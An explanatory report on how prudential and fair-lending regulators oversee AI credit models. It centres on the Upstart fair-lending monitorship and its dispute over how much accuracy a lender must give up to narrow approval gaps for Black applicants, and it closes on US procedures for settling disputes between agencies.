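# System-stability and individual-harm mandates over the same AI systems

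## Two public mandates over one AI system

Banks use statistical models and AI systems to decide who gets a loan and at what price, and to flag customers who may be laundering money. Public authorities supervise these systems under different legal duties. A prudential regulator is responsible for keeping banks and insurers solvent and soundly run. A conduct regulator oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The central bank is usually responsible for financial stability, meaning the soundness of the whole financial system rather than of any one firm. Some countries give these duties to one agency and others divide them among several, and officials with different duties can want different things from the same AI system or model.

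Suppose, for example, that a bank uses a credit model for personal loans. The model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, based on their income, debts and repayment history. The bank lends to applicants whose estimated chance of default is below a cut-off and turns away the rest.

A prudential examiner wants to know whether those estimates are right. If they are too low, the bank lends too much too cheaply, and the losses eat into the capital that protects depositors. The examiner therefore checks the bank's model risk management, which includes the testing, independent validation, monitoring and governance of its quantitative models. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation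 (FDIC). Under the guidance, reviewers examine a model's design, assumptions and data, normally before the bank uses it. Outcomes analysis then compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did. Monitoring continues because changes in products, customers and markets can make a model out of date. Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing inside the bank to force changes, a combination the agencies call "effective challenge". The guidance is not binding, and the agencies do not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

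The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and give losses, errors in financial statements and bad management decisions as examples. These are all harms to the bank. When a model refuses a creditworthy applicant, the bank forgoes a little interest, but the applicant may lose a car and, as a result, a job.

That applicant is the concern of a conduct examiner, or in the United States a fair-lending examiner. US law bars discrimination in lending and requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. Financier Worldwide's *Policing bot bankers* (2024), by three lawyers at Arnold & Porter, described how agencies were applying those old statutes to AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal conduct regulator for consumer credit, took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that it cannot give specific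 and accurate reasons for a refusal. Where the law covers unintended effects, an examiner also compares approval rates between groups. Because a ZIP code can stand in for ethnicity, a model that never receives an applicant's race can still refuse one group far more often than another. Harm to a protected group from a neutral rule or model, whether or not anyone intended it, is called disparate impact, and even a model that forecasts losses very well can cause it.

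A financial-stability authority has a different worry, that forty banks might buy the same model. If the model underrates defaults in a recession, all forty will have lent too much to the same sort of borrower and will cut back at once, even though each bank's copy could have passed its own validation. The Federal Reserve guidance applies a version of this idea within a single bank, saying the bank should add up the risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, sorts the risks of AI in finance under the same three headings of prudential, conduct and stability risk. It also notes that a few large technology firms supply much of the cloud and AI services that banks rely on.

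Examiners are already reviewing such models. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cites a June Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about AI in both activities.

### Why lawmakers separated the mandates

Most countries used to divide financial supervision by type of firm, with separate agencies for banks, insurers and securities dealers. In 1995 Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, proposed dividing it by purpose. His "twin peaks" design gives prudential supervision to one authority and conduct supervision to another, with each covering every kind of financial firm. According to Taylor, academics and policymakers had until then treated the structure of regulation as a secondary issue, if they noticed it at all.

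*Institutional Structure of Financial Regulation and Supervision* (Llewellyn, 2006), written for a World Bank seminar, sets out the reasoning for separate agencies. A firm can hurt people by going bust or by behaving badly, and the remedies differ. Taylor thought the two kinds of supervision needed such different styles and techniques that one organisation would struggle to do both. A single agency may also quietly favour one of its jobs, and the usual suspicion is that it will favour solvency. When the two objectives clash inside a single agency, officials settle the matter among themselves. Taylor considered this undesirable because choosing between solvency and fair treatment is a public policy decision, which politicians should make where voters can see. On this view, separation makes the conflict public but does not prevent it.

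Britain instead merged financial regulation into a single Financial Services Authority in 1997, partly because a financial conglomerate might until then have reported to nine regulators. Australia accepted something close to twin peaks in the same year, and the Netherlands followed in 2005 with its central bank as the prudential authority. After the financial crisis, Taylor (2009) concluded in *The Road From “Twin Peaks”* that some variant of his design would probably work better in the United States than a single regulator.

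When the US Treasury published its 2009 white paper, *Financial Regulatory Reform*, American bank supervisors were responsible for both bank soundness and consumer protection, and seven federal agencies helped write or enforce consumer rules. The white paper proposed a new consumer protection agency. Carpenter and Jickling (2010) explain the conflict between the two responsibilities in a Congressional Research Service report of the same title. A profitable product helps a bank meet its capital requirements and survive a shock, so a prudential supervisor tends to favor it, even though the profit may come from hidden fees. They quote the white paper's statement that examiners learn "to see the world through the lenses of institutions and markets, not consumers."

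In *Senate Report 111-176* (April 2010), the majority of the U.S. Senate Banking Committee argued that bank supervisors policed consumer protection to shield banks from lawsuits and bad publicity. Michael Barr, then at the Treasury, had testified that this approach "judges a bank's conduct toward consumers by its effect on the bank". A former head of the federal thrift supervisor told the committee that consumer compliance had always struggled to compete with safety and soundness for regulators' attention. Levitin (2011) later called consumer protection an "orphan mission" among the federal agencies. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, but it only partly separated the two mandates. The bureau became the main supervisor of consumer law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, while smaller banks kept one federal supervisor for both.

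Barr's criticism still applies to AI to some extent, since the 2026 guidance measures model risk by the bank's finances. But the conflict of interest only partly explains the mortgage crisis, because much of the worst lending happened at firms that no bank supervisor examined. According to the Treasury's own figures, federally regulated deposit-takers made only 6 percent of recent higher-priced mortgages to lower-income borrowers or in lower-income areas.

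### The case for one supervisor

John Dugan, who headed the OCC, gave that figure while arguing against the Treasury's plan. Dugan (2009) told the Senate Banking Committee that nobody can separate consumer protection from soundness in underwriting, the process of deciding who qualifies for a loan. His example was a consumer agency that requires lenders to offer a simple mortgage with a low down payment. Borrowers would like the mortgage, but loans with low down payments default more often, and under the Treasury's draft a bank supervisor could not have stopped the rule.

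In one case from the OCC's files, an OCC modelling expert noticed during a safety-and-soundness examination of a bank's mortgage scoring models that models under development included variables that raised fair-lending risks. The bank's modellers had included the variables because they made the models more consistent. The expert also supported the OCC's fair-lending examinations and so could weigh both concerns. The expert discussed alternatives with the bank, which revised the model before using it.

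This example is about the strongest argument for a single authority, and it counters the charge that consumer issues always lose out. In two other cases that Dugan attached, joint examinations of mortgages and credit cards, the only formal problem examiners raised concerned consumers. But he picked the cases, and he was defending his agency's powers. He didn't name the bank or give any measure of how the revision affected accuracy or approvals. The example shows that one supervisor can reconcile the two mandates, but not how often one did.

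The Senate committee's Republican minority worried about the reverse failure. It pointed to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the giant mortgage companies that needed the largest bailouts of the crisis. One department had set their consumer standards while a separate office supervised their soundness, and the minority argued that the standards had undermined the companies' solvency. It gave no loss figures to support this. The concern does not depend on that example, though, because an agency responsible only for protecting consumers has little reason to consider what a rule costs a bank.

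### How the mandates collide over an AI system

Regulators can use the same measure but tolerate different levels of it. Suppose a bank has two candidate models. Model A approves 50 percent of the comparison group and 30 percent of a protected group, and 4.0 percent of its borrowers default. Model B approves 48 percent and 36 percent, and 4.3 percent default. The adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of a protected group divided by that of the comparison group, is 0.60 for A and 0.75 for B. To a fair-lending examiner, B may be a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the lender's legitimate need with smaller gaps between groups. The last step of the usual three-step test for disparate impact is to look for such an alternative. To a prudential examiner, B means 0.3 percentage points of extra default. Both examiners have read the figures correctly, and validation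 cannot determine how much accuracy the bank should give up.

Controls can also contradict each other. Suppose a bank's monitoring system flags a customer's transfers as possible money laundering, and the bank files a report with the authorities. Secrecy rules forbid the bank to tell the customer about the report, because a launderer who was warned could move the money. If the bank then closes the account, fair treatment calls for an explanation, but the bank has to leave out the part that matters most to the customer.

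A system may fall under one regulator's rules and outside the other's. The April 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. Consumer law has no such gap. The Arnold & Porter lawyers say regulators often repeat that there is "no AI exception", and they report a CFPB warning that a chatbot may break the law if it gets legally required information wrong. So conduct rules fully apply to a generative chatbot that explains loan terms to a bank's customers, while the main prudential text on models does not cover it. The agencies add that a bank's own governance should decide what controls such tools need.

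The last kind of conflict is over attention and staff. Supervisors compete for skilled people with the firms they supervise, and Llewellyn notes that the firms can usually pay considerably more. A modelling team with ten models to review and time for six has to rank them. The guidance suggests portfolio size as one measure of a model's importance. Ranking by size would put a small consumer-loan model near the bottom, however much its decisions harm applicants.

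### Where the mandates agree

Much of an examination serves both mandates. Wrong income records distort the loss forecast and also lead lenders to refuse people who should have had a loan. A validator needs documentation to work out why a model behaves as it does, and an employee needs it to explain a refusal. Crisanto and colleagues found that the common themes of AI guidance, such as reliability, accountability, transparency and fairness, were already present in ordinary financial regulation, though they warn of possible trade-offs among these themes.

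The OCC's newest framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026) reflects the overlap between the two mandates. It covers banks' use of "Super Intelligence" (SI), including for credit decisions. US federal agencies have used that term since autumn 2026 for what US law calls artificial intelligence. One list in the framework includes data governance, compliance, testing, documentation and extensions to model risk management. The April bulletin had moved the other way on credit scoring by withdrawing a 1997 OCC guide whose appendix treated soundness and compliance issues together.

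Shared validation is limited, though, because a bank learns who repays only among the people it lent to. Outcomes analysis can confirm that approved borrowers performed as predicted, but it reveals almost nothing about the refused applicants who would have repaid, the group a conduct regulator most wants to know about.

### Three questions for every case

Dugan objected that the consumer agency's view would always prevail over a bank supervisor's. In response, the Senate bill let a council of regulators set aside a CFPB rule that endangered the banking or financial system, and the final law kept that power. Other countries have different rules for which regulator prevails, or have left the question open.

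A bank with two supervisors may receive conflicting instructions, which leaves its own staff to make the trade-off between system stability and individual harm. That is a strange way to settle a question of public policy. With a single supervisor, the bank receives one set of instructions, and officials have already made the trade-off, perhaps without writing it down.

Regulators can sign cooperation agreements and hold joint meetings for years without changing any model, so the test is whether any record shows that a decision changed. Dugan's mortgage example is thin, but it meets this test because an examiner objected to certain variables and the bank built a different model.

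## Upstart's lending model: how much accuracy to give up for fairer approvals

Upstart Network, a California company, runs a lending platform for banks and credit unions. Its machine-learning model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or repay early, and the platform uses those predictions to set an interest rate and to approve or refuse the loan. Between 2020 and 2024, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax tested the model for discrimination, using data that Upstart supplied. The firm and the company eventually agreed on almost everything except how much accuracy a lender must give up to approve more Black applicants.

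### How Upstart came to have a monitor

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, accused Upstart of "educational redlining". The group had requested quotes from Upstart's website for a hypothetical 24-year-old New Yorker who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans, changing only the college. A graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, a Hispanic-serving institution, would have paid $1,724 more. Upstart replied that the group had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months, and that changes to the model and the test credit file during that time explained about half of the differences. The group rejected this, and Relman Colfax later took no side.

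Democratic senators then questioned Upstart, which sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by incoming students' admission-test scores. More than 95 percent of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half. In a review posted by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the senators criticized Upstart's method of testing for disparate impact and urged the CFPB to re-examine how lenders used school data. The CFPB had already issued Upstart a no-action letter in 2017, saying it had no present intention to take fair-lending action over the model as long as Upstart regularly reported lending and compliance information. The bureau issued another in November 2020.

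Upstart stopped using test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where one minority group made up at least 80 percent of students had the same average ranking as other colleges. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its results do not show how much these changes helped.

Three parties signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) on December 1: Upstart, the student group and the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation that had joined the complaint. Upstart would pay Relman Colfax up to $1.75 million to act as an independent monitor, and the firm's pay could not depend on its findings. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, and in return the two groups promised not to sue it for lending discrimination while the agreement ran. If Upstart refused a recommendation,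 the groups could end the agreement and sue over discrimination, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart comply. The contract barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific results on any test.

Relman Colfax published four reports titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. The initial report (April 2021) covers the history and the law, the second (November 2021) sets out the tests, and the third (September 2022) contains most of the published numbers. The final report (March 2024) describes the disagreement that ended the project.

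Upstart gave the monitor borrower records, a list of input variables, and the race, sex and age labels it uses in its own testing. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not know an applicant's race, so Upstart estimates it from surname and location. Someone estimated to be 50 percent likely to be Black and 50 percent likely to be white counts as half a member of each group. Upstart did not have to disclose its source code. The monitor built a replica of the model to experiment on, and planned to retrain promising versions inside Upstart's own systems. It tested only applicants who met the minimum requirements of at least one partner bank, so its results leave out any gaps that the banks' own rules cause. A rough comparison for early 2021 suggested that those rules did not change the mix of applicants much.

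### The three-step test

The monitor applied the disparate impact test as it stood before a 2026 federal rule removed disparate impact from credit regulation. The first of the test's three steps is to establish whether the model puts a protected group at a material disadvantage. If it does, the lender must show that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The last step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative that would still meet that need. If one exists, the lender breaks the law by keeping the original. In court, the lender has to prove the business need, and the person suing has to prove the rest.

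The monitor measured disadvantage in approvals with the adverse impact ratio, which compares approval rates between groups. It went on to the later steps only if the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant, meaning chance was unlikely to explain it. For interest rates, it divided the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary, and set the limit at 0.30.

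US employment regulators use a rule of thumb of 0.80, the "four-fifths rule". In the second report, the monitor justified a stricter threshold for automated credit models on the grounds that a modeller can change one input, rerun the model and see fairly precisely how accuracy and approvals change. This is much harder to do with a hiring test. The monitor added that many financial institutions already used 0.90 internally.

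The threshold also stops tiny effects on one group from blocking large gains for another. Suppose an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, the drop for women could rule the alternative out.

The monitor did not adjust the ratios for credit history or income, although lenders may lawfully consider both. Standard credit criteria often produce gaps themselves, and another set of criteria might predict repayment as well with smaller gaps. Adjusting for the existing criteria would hide that possibility. A ratio below 0.90 therefore means that someone has to look for alternative criteria, but it does not prove discrimination.

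### What the monitor found

A lender may not use race or a close proxy for it in a credit model. A close proxy is a variable that helps the model mainly because it reveals who belongs to the group. The law treats this as intentional discrimination, so the monitor tested for it separately. It tried to predict each borrower's race and national origin from all of Upstart's input variables, and scored the predictions from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Random guessing based on each group's share of borrowers scored 0.434. Two models that used Upstart's variables scored 0.495 and 0.480, so the variables revealed very little about race.

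For sex, guessing scored 0.649 and the better model 0.748, which the monitor did not consider a substantial gain. For age, the score rose much more, from 0.062 to 0.557. Many credit variables measure lengths of time, which grow as people get older. To check whether these variables did more than reveal age, the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on those 62 or older, with and without the variables. Removing them had a small but statistically significant effect, which suggests that they carry some information beyond age. Upstart still agreed to limit how far certain variables, such as graduation year, could distinguish among older applicants.

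In a joint release, NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *LDF, Upstart, and Student Borrower Protection Center Announce Second in a Series* (2021), the parties called the result on race "a key finding", since Upstart's use of education data had started the dispute. The test was limited, however, because a machine-learning model combines its inputs into new variables as it trains, and the monitor could not determine whether any of those combinations acted as proxies.

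Upstart's model still produced a gap in approvals. In the first quarter of 2021, the ratio of Black applicants' approval rate to that of non-Hispanic white applicants was below 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio was above 0.90, while Hispanic, Asian and older applicants were approved slightly more often than their comparison groups. By early 2022, Hispanic applicants were also approved less often than their comparison group, though their ratio was above 0.90, and the ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90. None of the gaps in interest rates reached the monitor's limit. The public reports do not give the ratios, so readers cannot tell whether the ratio for Black applicants was 0.89 or 0.60.

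### The search for an alternative

Because of the gap for Black applicants, the monitor next considered whether the model met a business need. It assumed that Upstart could show this, since predicting default and early repayment probably counts. It then searched for alternative models, using a program that tried many subsets of Upstart's existing variables and retuned the settings that control training. The monitor measured each new model's accuracy and approval ratios.

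The monitor would recommend an alternative model only if it performed about as well as the existing model, which the monitor called the Baseline, and passed reasonable model risk management checks, such as performing similarly on different validation samples. The alternative also could not create a significant new gap for another protected group. For example, the monitor would reject a model that helped Black applicants but pushed the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.91 to below 0.90. Nor could the alternative significantly worsen a gap where the ratio was already below 0.90, or predict risk much less accurately for one group than for another.

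So the search already included much of what a prudential examiner would want. Relman Colfax never asked Upstart to use a model that failed validation. They disagreed about how accurate a model had to be beyond passing validation.

Upstart measures accuracy with one confidential metric, which the monitor called the Error Metric. It reflects errors in predicting both default and early repayment, so a lower score is better. The monitor estimated the effects of the two alternatives that stood out, using a sample of applicants from early 2021.

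| Compared with the Baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error Metric | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of partner banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Their annual rate of return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |

Both models raised approvals for Black applicants, and Model 4 lifted every group the monitor tested to at least 0.90. The profit figures assume that the Baseline predicts every borrower correctly, which the monitor knew to be false. On loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted more defaults than occurred, and Model 4's predictions were closest to the actual outcomes. The profit figures also leave out refused applicants who would have repaid.

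To decide whether 4.8 points was too much, the monitor looked at how uncertain the Baseline's own score was. Modellers commonly divide past borrowers into five parts, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, repeating until each part has served as the test. The scores vary between parts, and from that spread the monitor calculated a 68 percent chance that the Baseline's average score on a similar set of borrowers would land within 10 points of the reported figure. It called this range the Uncertainty Interval and reasoned that Upstart, by choosing to use the Baseline, had accepted any performance within it. Model 2 fell inside the interval. The monitor would not have recommended Model 4 because it fell outside the interval, though it was still within the wider 95 percent range of 20 points.

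Two further tests supported the view that 4.8 points might not matter much. In one, the monitor trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018, one of which had smaller gaps for Black borrowers. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on held-out loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, where it did better on two of five subsets. This evidence is thin because it covers one quarter and uses a stand-in for Upstart's real model. The monitor had also used data up to 2021 to choose which variables to drop, so information from the test period leaked into the fairer model, with unknown effect.

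The other test ignored early repayment and compared how well the models identified borrowers who defaulted. Model 2 did as well as the Baseline, which suggests that much of its extra error came from misjudging early repayment. Early repayment costs a lender future interest but not the money it lent. Model 4 identified fewer of the borrowers who defaulted, but it was also less likely to wrongly flag borrowers who did not.

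Upstart never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2, because it had updated its own model before the monitor finished. Such updates could be large. The trade site Compliance Alliance reports that Upstart told the CFPB in April 2022 that it planned to add a significant number of new variables. Instead of Model 2, Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart use the firm's method to search for alternatives at each update and adopt any that met the conditions, including a score inside the Uncertainty Interval.

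### The impasse

Upstart agreed that its accuracy scores were uncertain but refused to use the Uncertainty Interval as the standard. Instead, it ran the current and alternative models on the same sets of borrowers, measured the difference in accuracy on each set, and checked whether one model was consistently more accurate.

An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B apply for loans. The lender's current model approves 4,800 of group A, or 60 percent, and 900 of group B, or 45 percent. The adverse impact ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. Of the 5,700 borrowers, 285 default, or 5.0 percent. A fairer model approves 4,720 of group A, or 59 percent, and 1,080 of group B, or 54 percent. The ratio rises to 0.915, above the monitor's threshold. Of these 5,800 borrowers, 319 default, or 5.5 percent.

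Suppose the current model's default rate could plausibly fall between 4.4 and 5.6 percent on a new set of borrowers. The fairer model's 5.5 percent is inside that range, so it passes the monitor's test. Suppose also that the lender runs both models on the same borrowers many times and estimates that the fairer model's default rate is 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points higher. That range does not include zero, so the fairer model fails Upstart's test.

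Both results can be true because a bad batch of borrowers hurts both models at once. One batch might produce default rates of 4.6 and 5.1 percent, and another 5.4 and 5.9 percent. The rates move by 0.8 points from batch to batch, while the gap between the models stays at 0.5. (Upstart's real metric scores prediction errors rather than counting defaults, but the logic is the same.)

Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, because it removes the chance variation that both models share. But with enough borrowers, a lender could use it to detect a difference too small to matter, such as a hundredth of a point. The comparison also favors the existing model, because engineers tune that model to score as well as possible on the chosen metric, so almost any alternative will score a little worse. The monitor warned in the final report that a lender that insists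 on equal scores will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that its testing program could become "window-dressing".

The Uncertainty Interval has a weakness too, because its width depends on how noisy the tests are, which has little to do with how much money a lender can afford to lose. A lender with an erratic model would have to accept a bigger drop in accuracy than a lender with a steady one. The width also depends on how the tests are run. Upstart said it used at least 15 test scores rather than five, which by the monitor's calculation would shrink the interval to about 5 points. Model 2, at 4.8 points, would only just have fit. The monitor considered that interval too narrow because the extra scores were not independent.

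Neither method puts a dollar value on the difference, so someone still has to decide whether the extra approvals in group B are worth the added losses. In the invented example, the fairer model approves 180 more people in group B and 80 fewer in group A, with 34 more defaults. If each loan is $10,000 and the lender loses 70 percent of a loan that defaults, the extra defaults cost $238,000 on $58 million of lending, before counting interest from the 100 additional loans.

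### The argument from consistency

Relman Colfax also argued that lenders already tolerate less accurate models. A model usually does worse on later borrowers than it did in development, and some lenders accept a drop of up to 5 percent. A lender that does so has little basis for rejecting a fairer model over the same drop. In the monitor's experience, some lenders set a fixed tolerance and accept any alternative model within it, and some of them allow larger drops than the monitor proposed for Upstart.

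Upstart replied that this might work for some lenders but not for a technology company whose business depends on predicting as accurately as possible. It relies on money from banks and investors, who are very sensitive to errors in predicting default and early repayment.

The monitor's figures partly support this. Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so it would have gained directly from either alternative. The banks and investors would have borne the 3.6 percent cut in expected profit under Model 2, and if returns had disappointed them for long enough, they could have moved their money elsewhere. A prudential regulator would care most about this effect, because the losses fall on the institutions it supervises.

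The consistency argument is also weaker against Upstart than against a bank with a 5 percent rule. A lender may tolerate a 5 percent decline because every model declines, and choosing a less accurate model adds to that decline. Upstart was also stricter, telling the monitor that it typically replaced a model only if the new one was at least 1 point better on the Error Metric. By that standard, differences of less than a point are not worth acting on, so Upstart would struggle to justify rejecting a fairer model that was less than a point worse, but Model 2 was nearly 5 points worse.

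### What Upstart changed

Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before every model update, uses the 0.90 threshold, screens for proxies with a method based on the monitor's, and applies the remaining conditions for an acceptable alternative. It also developed a new search for alternatives, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects group disparities in the first and provides feedback to reduce them. But because of operating costs, Upstart planned to use this method for disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would use an older method. The monitor wanted Upstart to use the better method whenever the ratio was below 0.90.

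Upstart also proposed a special lending program, a type that credit law permits, that would offer lower rates to disadvantaged groups identified by neighborhood. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

When the project ended, the parties issued a release, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024). In it, Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of government and regulatory affairs, said that the company's own measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's, a claim the monitor had not checked. So there is good evidence that Upstart changed its procedures, but no published evidence that the approval gap for Black applicants narrowed.

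### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

Hoopes told *American Banker* that there should be no trade-off. In *American Banker*'s *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024), Upstart said its model approved 116 percent more Black applicants than a traditional model would, at interest rates 36 percent lower. Zest AI, another vendor of lending models, claimed its software helped lenders approve 41 percent more Black applicants with no increase in risk. Verity Credit Union in Seattle, a Zest customer, reported 177 percent more loans to Black borrowers in its first year, with normal default rates so far.

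These are the companies' own figures, and they compare new models with older, cruder ones. Replacing a poor model can improve both accuracy and approvals, but the figures don't show that a lender with a well-tuned model can narrow the gap further without losing accuracy. Approvals for Black applicants can also rise without narrowing the gap, if approvals for white applicants rise just as much. In 2019 the CFPB reported Upstart's own comparison with a traditional model, in which approvals were 27 percent higher overall and 23 to 29 percent higher for each racial, ethnic and sex group. The bureau did not replicate the analysis.

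Academic research gives somewhat more reason for optimism. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) relies on a computer science finding, called model multiplicity, that many different models perform about equally well on most prediction problems. These models can make different decisions about the same person and affect groups differently. A lender that builds a single model for accuracy has picked one of many, possibly one with an unnecessarily large gap between groups. The article argues that lenders should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory ones.

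In a 2023 study of machine-learning credit models, the nonprofit research group FinRegLab and Stanford researchers found that automated searches for fairer models generally improved fairness more, and reduced accuracy less, than the older practice of dropping individual variables. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a method for simple scoring models that either finds a fairer model with no loss of performance or proves that none exists. With a method like this, a lender and a regulator could at least agree on whether such a model exists.

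Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) are more cautious, warning that a model that looks fairer and just as accurate on the data used to find it may not stay that way on new borrowers. They conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative will work, and that the definition must include some standard of reasonableness.

Relman Colfax acknowledged the research questioning the trade-off but said that, in its experience, some loss on the lender's chosen metric was common. The two positions are fairly compatible. Multiplicity makes it likely that a careful search, especially a first one, will find some improvement in fairness without losing accuracy, but that improvement may not be large enough to reach 0.90. Upstart's Model 4 reached 0.90, but with a loss of accuracy that Upstart's partners would have borne.

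### Who could have settled it

The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. Federal commentary on credit discrimination said that a practice could be illegal if the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a less harmful practice. Courts had worded this test in several other ways, and the monitor knew of no case that applied any version to a comparison like this one.

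Regulators had not settled the question either. Patrice Ficklin, who headed fair lending at the CFPB, said in 2023 that rigorous searches for less discriminatory alternatives were a critical part of compliance, but she did not say how much accuracy a lender should give up. Hoopes, on the other hand, told American Banker that nothing indicated that prudential regulators were "comfortable with sacrificing credit risk prediction". He recalled the subprime mortgage crisis, when lenders pursued loan volume without caring whether borrowers could repay.

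Hoopes was describing silence, not a prohibition, and his company had an interest in reading that silence cautiously. The subprime comparison also fits Model 2 poorly, because that model identified defaulters as well as the Baseline did. It fits Model 4 better. Still, a bank that buys loans through Upstart has to answer to its own examiners for losses, and a conduct regulator's encouragement will not help it much with them.

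Stephen Hayes, who led the monitoring team at Relman Colfax, thought lenders were overstating their precision. He told *American Banker* that models fail when the economy or the population changes, and that if you believe half a percent on a development metric separates profit from loss, you are "probably kidding yourself". He wanted guidance from the banking regulators. Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay AI tests lending models, doubted that regulators would solve the problem, and several experts predicted that lenders would game any fixed threshold.

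The final report nevertheless asked the CFPB and the bank regulators to explain how lenders should identify, assess and adopt alternatives. Upstart and both advocacy groups joined the request. The closest guidance was the OCC's 1997 guide to credit scoring, which said a lender might have to substitute a "comparably predictive variable" if the system would still pass validation and discriminate less. The guide, which the OCC has since withdrawn, did not specify how close the substitute's predictive power had to be.

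## United States: bank examiners and the consumer bureau

In 2024 Upstart and its monitor sought guidance from agencies that Congress had expected to disagree. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the CFPB, contains procedures for disputes between the bureau and the prudential regulators, but hardly any uses of them are known. In 2025 and 2026 the federal government instead ended much of the argument over credit models by dropping disparate impact from its credit rules and telling bank examiners to concentrate on financial risk.

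### The procedures Congress wrote

The bureau must consult the prudential regulators before it proposes a rule and during public comment. If a regulator objects in writing, the bureau must publish the objection and its response with the final rule, but it can still adopt the rule. Where the bureau and another agency could both write rules under a consumer finance law, the U.S. Code gives the bureau sole authority to write them.

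A regulator that still objects can petition the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that can set aside a bureau rule. PolicyRisk, a site that publishes federal statutes with plain-language summaries, describes the process. The regulator must first try in good faith to settle the matter with the bureau, and it must file its petition within 10 days of the rule's publication. The council can pause the rule for up to 90 days while it decides. Canceling the rule requires the votes of two-thirds of the serving members, or seven of ten when every voting seat is filled. A member may vote only after their agency has publicly concluded that the rule endangers the banking system or the country's financial stability. Courts can review the council's decision.

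This veto might stop a sweeping consumer rule, but it does little to resolve a dispute over one bank's AI credit model, because an examiner's finding is not a rule and one bank's extra defaults rarely threaten the financial system.

*Supervision of very large banks, savings associations, and credit unions*, a section of the U.S. Code, sets out a separate procedure for disputes over a single institution. It covers institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, which have both a prudential examiner and a bureau examiner. The two agencies must examine the bank at the same time unless the bank asks them not to. Each must send its draft report to the other, allow at least 30 days for comments, and consider those comments before it acts. If the draft findings conflict, the bank can ask for a joint statement, which the agencies must issue within 30 days. If they still disagree or miss the deadline,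 the bank has another 30 days to appeal to a three-person panel, which decides by majority vote.

In the earlier hypothetical, Model B approves more applicants from a protected group than Model A but also has more defaults. Suppose the bureau's draft report tells the bank to adopt Model B and the OCC's draft criticizes Model B's losses. The bank asks for a joint statement, gets none and appeals. The panel must rule within 30 days of receiving a complete file and publish the ruling without confidential details. Within about three months, the bank would have a public answer to the question that Upstart and its monitor never settled.

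The panel's makeup favors soundness, though. One member comes from the bureau and one from the prudential regulator in the dispute, and neither may have worked on the findings under appeal. The third seat rotates among the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the National Credit Union Administration, excluding any agency in the dispute. All four are prudential regulators, so they always hold two of the three seats. Only the institution can appeal, not the applicants whom Model A refused. The law also preserves each agency's power to enforce its own statutes, so a bank that won its appeal could still face an enforcement case.

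Smaller banks have no such procedure, because one prudential regulator enforces both kinds of law at these banks. The bureau may add its own examiners to a sample of that regulator's examinations. If the bureau suspects a serious violation, it can recommend action, and the regulator has 60 days to reply but need not agree.

### Why the procedures sat idle

Brian Johnson, a former deputy director of the bureau, gave the fullest account of the examination procedure in *The Curious Case of Dodd–Frank, Section 1025(e)* (2020). He argued that the agencies had used a May 2012 memorandum on coordinating examinations to avoid the procedure. One of the memorandum's aims, according to Dodd Frank Update, was to "decrease the risk of conflicting supervisory directives". But it left out most soundness examinations, including reviews of the quality of a bank's loans, unless they also assessed consumer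 products. It also let the agencies examine a bank in different supervisory cycles even if the bank had not asked for that. Johnson found no legal basis for either exception.

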